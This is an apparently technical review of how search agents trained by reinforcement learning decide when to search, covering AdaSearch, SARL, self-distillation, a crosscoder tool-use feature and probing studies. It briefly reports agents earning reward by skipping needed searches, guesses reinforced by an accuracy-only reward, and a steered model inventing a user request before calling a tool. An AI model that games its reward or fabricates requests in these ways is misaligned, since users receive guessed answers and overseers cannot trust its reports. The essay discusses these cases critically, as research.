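The model first writes some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers. The surrounding software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text. The model reads them, reasons again, and either writes another query or answers. *Search-E1* (2026) describes the training as GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer. According to *RECON* (2025), the training update covers only the tokens the model wrote. Otherwise the model would also learn to imitate the retrieved passages.

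Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B in this way with GRPO. Each search query returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 11.4% to 34.8%.

In another published example, a search agent was asked whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles. The agent searched once, received three passages that were all about Stark, and correctly answered "Jonathan Stark". None of the passages included the number of titles Leconte won, so the agent either remembered or guessed. In Search-R1's training, this answer would earn the full reward, and GRPO would reinforce the decision to stop searching as strongly as the useful query.

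To answer such questions reliably, an agent has to notice that a fact is missing, request it, judge what comes back and use it. Answer accuracy doesn't measure these abilities separately. *Harness-1* (2026) notes that when an agent fails, the reward often doesn't show whether it searched badly, forgot evidence, failed to verify it or kept the wrong documents.

Suppose two agents each face 100 questions. Both could answer 30 correctly from memory and another 50 only by searching.

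| | Searches only when it must | Always searches |
|---|---|---|
| Questions searched | 70 | 100 |
| Right answers from memory | 30 | 0 |
| Right answers after searching | 50 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The first agent's behaviour depends on which facts it has learned. The second agent's activations might not separate the two groups of questions, or they might separate them perfectly without affecting what it does. Accuracy and the number of searches can't distinguish these cases.

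### A feature that triggers tool calls

The most direct look inside a model trained to use tools comes from Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with ToolRL, a version trained by reinforcement learning to write structured calls to tools listed in its prompt. Their method of model diffing was the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths, but each feature has a separate direction for each model:

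trained model's activations ≈ sum of (feature strength × its direction in the trained model)

base model's activations ≈ sum of (the same feature strength × its direction in the base model)

A feature whose direction has zero length in the base model contributes only to the trained model. The researchers mostly used a variant that reserves some features for each model in advance. In the crosscoder that produced their main result, 819 of the 8,192 features were reserved for the trained model and 819 for the base model, and the two models shared the rest.

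They looked for features that were active on tool-use text and rarely active on general text, then steered the trained model at layer 13:

new activation = old activation + (α − 1) × feature strength × direction

With α set to 32, this adds 31 times the feature's usual contribution. The researchers scored a response as correct if it called a tool whose name appeared in the prompt. These are the largest gains on 40 prompts:

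| Features steered | Number of features | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the trained model | 1 | 65.0 |
| Shared by both models | 5 | 47.5 |
| Shared by both models | 38 | 62.5 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 |

The single feature, number 136, responds to formatting, such as the marker that opens a tool call. Steering a single feature gave gains of at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested. But shared features could produce almost the same effect, so tool use isn't confined to one place. Each gain comes from the best of several steering strengths, and the researchers haven't repeated the test on new prompts.

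The scoring makes the 65 points look more impressive than they are. In the paper's example, the prompt offers tools for handling lists and text. Without steering, the model says the user's request is unclear and asks for details. With steering, it invents a request to split five numbers into chunks of two, then calls the right tool for it. The scoring counts this as an improvement, although asking for details was arguably the better response.

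The starting score is also unclear. The unmodified ToolRL model named a listed tool on 19 of 100 prompts. Replacing its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised this to 57 without steering. The 65-point gain from steering must have started from a baseline below 57%, since a score can't exceed 100%. If that baseline was the unmodified model's score, much of the gain could come from the reconstruction rather than from feature 136. Shportko and colleagues suggest that reconstruction removes noise. It could also push the model towards tool use, since half the crosscoder's training examples were about tools.

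The researchers suggest that setting the feature to zero could suppress tool calls, but they didn't test this. The evidence so far shows only that strengthening the feature can produce tool calls. They also didn't compare it with random vectors of the same size. Steering the features reserved for the base model had no effect, but the design guarantees this, because those features have no direction in the trained model.

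The study examined tool calls in general and did not test retrieval. A feature for the format of a call could help explain how a search agent issues a query, but not how it detects that information is missing or evaluates the results. Shportko and colleagues did not try a prompt designed to elicit tool use from the base model, so they don't claim that it lacked the ability.

### Deciding whether to search

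Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, measured the first of these abilities through behaviour. They had the agent answer each question without searching, and counted a search as unnecessary if that answer was right. Their search-decision score is

F1 = 2M / (2M + W + U)

where M is the number of questions the agent rightly answers from memory, W the number it wrongly answers from memory, and U the number of unnecessary searches. In the invented example, the selective agent scores 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 0 + 0) = 1 and the other agent scores 0.

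The published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model also scored 0. It searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them without searching. This sounds worse than it is, because necessary searches add nothing to F1, and the model's decision to search was right for the other 72.4%. A model that never searched made the right decision on only 27.6% of questions, yet the published averages imply an F1 of about 43% for it. (The paper reports 27.6%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

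Search-R1's reward does little to discourage unnecessary searches, since they lower it only when the results mislead the model. Some developers reward agents for using fewer searches, and *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) surveys several such methods. Lin and colleagues object that an agent can then earn reward by avoiding searches it needs.

AdaSearch trains a model to answer questions separately from training it to decide when to search. The model first learns to answer both from memory and with a search engine, with a separate GRPO group for each. The researchers then sample several answers from memory for every training question and label the question as solvable if enough are right. In the second stage, the model learns to predict this label after writing out its reasoning. The agent had the best F1 and accuracy among the selective methods tested,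 though Search-R1 was slightly more accurate. These results suggest that an agent can learn to predict fairly well when it needs to search.

### Keeping track of what is missing

When a question depends on several facts, the model must make this decision again after every search. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term search-state awareness for recognising what a search has found and what is still missing. In one of the paper's examples, Search-R1 has to name a political office held by two successive occupants of a Scottish castle. It writes that the retrieved text doesn't name one, but eventually answers "Earl of Lauderdale", which is a title rather than a political office.

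Their training method, SARL, makes the model reread its own attempt in a fresh context. The model lists the facts the question requires and checks whether the search covered them all. If any are missing, the model continues with this assessment as feedback. The reward favours assessments that lead to a right answer, heavily penalises those that turn a right answer into a wrong one, and shrinks by a fifth for each assessment after the first. The trained agent works without these assessments.

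SARL averaged 42.9% on ten benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for Search-R1 trained on the same 45,000 questions. SARL also searched more on HotpotQA, averaging 7.9 searches per question to Search-R1's 3.2. More searching alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because another agent, ReSeek, averaged 8.8 searches on HotpotQA but scored 43.6% there, compared with SARL's 61.4%. When the researchers replaced SARL's assessments with random verdicts during training, validation accuracy ended at 41.2% instead of 55.5%, so the content of the assessments matters.

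To measure awareness directly, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read 100 attempts by each agent and judge whether the agent recognised both what it had found and what it lacked. SARL met both conditions and answered correctly in 42% of attempts, compared with 24% for Search-R1. But awareness is supposed to explain accuracy, and these figures already include accuracy because they count only correct answers. Without that requirement, SARL scores 49% and the baselines score between 24% and 35%. SARL's 14-point lead over the best baseline is only about twice its standard error. GPT-5.2 also saw the correct answers, although it was told to ignore whether the agent was right.

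The researchers argue that this ability exists before SARL training, because the original Qwen2.5-7B labelled 73.2% of Search-R1's wrong attempts as incomplete. They don't report how often it gave correct attempts the same label. A model that called every attempt incomplete would score 100% on this test, and they prompted the model to choose "incomplete" when in doubt.

### A teacher that has already seen the solution

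Yang and colleagues tried to give search agents more detailed feedback than one reward per answer. When at least one attempt at a question succeeded, they showed the model a successful attempt and computed its token probabilities with that solution in view. They then trained the same model, without the solution, to match those probabilities at every token of its own attempt.

The teacher often did better than the student in tests, but the student didn't reliably catch up. The student's success rate stayed near zero for much of training. It fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question, a failure the researchers call decoding collapse. Counting searches could miss this, since an agent can write plausible queries about the wrong subject.

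Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher behaves as if it has already found the evidence, while the student still has to look for it. In their example, the teacher is given the tennis attempt as a solution. After reading it, the teacher does not need to look up Leconte's titles, so its probabilities could teach the student to skip a search the student needs. The teacher also changes with every update to the student. Failures then lead to more failures, because the method has no solution to show the teacher when every attempt at a question fails.

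Making the teacher change more slowly helped, but it solved only part of the problem. At each step, the researchers set the teacher's weights to a mix of 95% its old weights and 5% the student's. The resulting agent averaged 20.6% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 11.4% for the original model and 34.8% for GRPO. Showing successful attempts to a separate, larger teacher also made the results worse.

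### Hidden signs that a model needs a tool

Researchers have probed for the need to use a tool in models that weren't trained as search agents. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. They offered four models a search tool for 817 factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the tool on 69 of the 215 questions where it was necessary and on 108 of the 602 where it wasn't.

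Linear probes could often predict both whether a model needed a tool and whether it would call one, though need was harder to predict on factual questions than in arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most mismatches between need and tool use arise between recognising the need and acting on it. Their method favours this conclusion because they trained the probe to match the actual need. Its output will therefore tend to agree with the need, and the remaining errors will appear to lie in the action.

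Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a stronger signal in six models: before a model had written anything, a probe could predict whether it would fail without a tool (AUROC 0.89 to 0.96). Difficulty labels don't fully explain this, because the AUROC was at least 0.83 within each of three difficulty levels. But the hard factual tasks used invented people and events, and the hard arithmetic used enormous numbers, so the wording alone could reveal much of the need for a tool. A text-only baseline would show how well the wording predicts that need.

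Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, stating either that it could solve the task directly or needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. As with the probes that stop a model early, the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal the probe detects.

A literature search in October 2026 found no comparable probe of an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The nearest work includes *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes for signs that an agent will soon need to recall earlier material. It compares the probe with controls based on surface text and describes its findings as predictive, not causal.

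A study of search agents would need at least three models: a base model, a version trained like Search-R1 and a selective version trained like AdaSearch. All three should read the same attempts, so that differences in what they write don't affect the comparison. A probe should use their activations just before each query or answer to predict whether the model already has the fact it needs. Predicting whether the model will search would not work for Search-R1's first step, because Search-R1 always searches then.

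*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) suggests a way to obtain the labels. It pauses an agent before its next action, asks it about one missing fact and samples 32 answers without letting it search further. The share of correct answers would show whether the agent could already supply the fact. Researchers would have to make these labels separately for each model, since training may change which facts a model can supply. They would also need a text-only baseline that includes the number of earlier searches and how famous the subject is, because models tend to supply more facts about famous people.

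If probes could read the need to search as well in Search-R1 as in its base model, training would have preserved that information while teaching the agent to search regardless. If they read it less well, training might have weakened the information or moved it to another layer or form. Steering could then test whether the selective agent uses this information. Adding the direction for "fact missing" should make that agent search for facts it already knows more often than adding a random vector of the same size does. Subtracting the direction should make the agent answer without searching when it needs to look something up.
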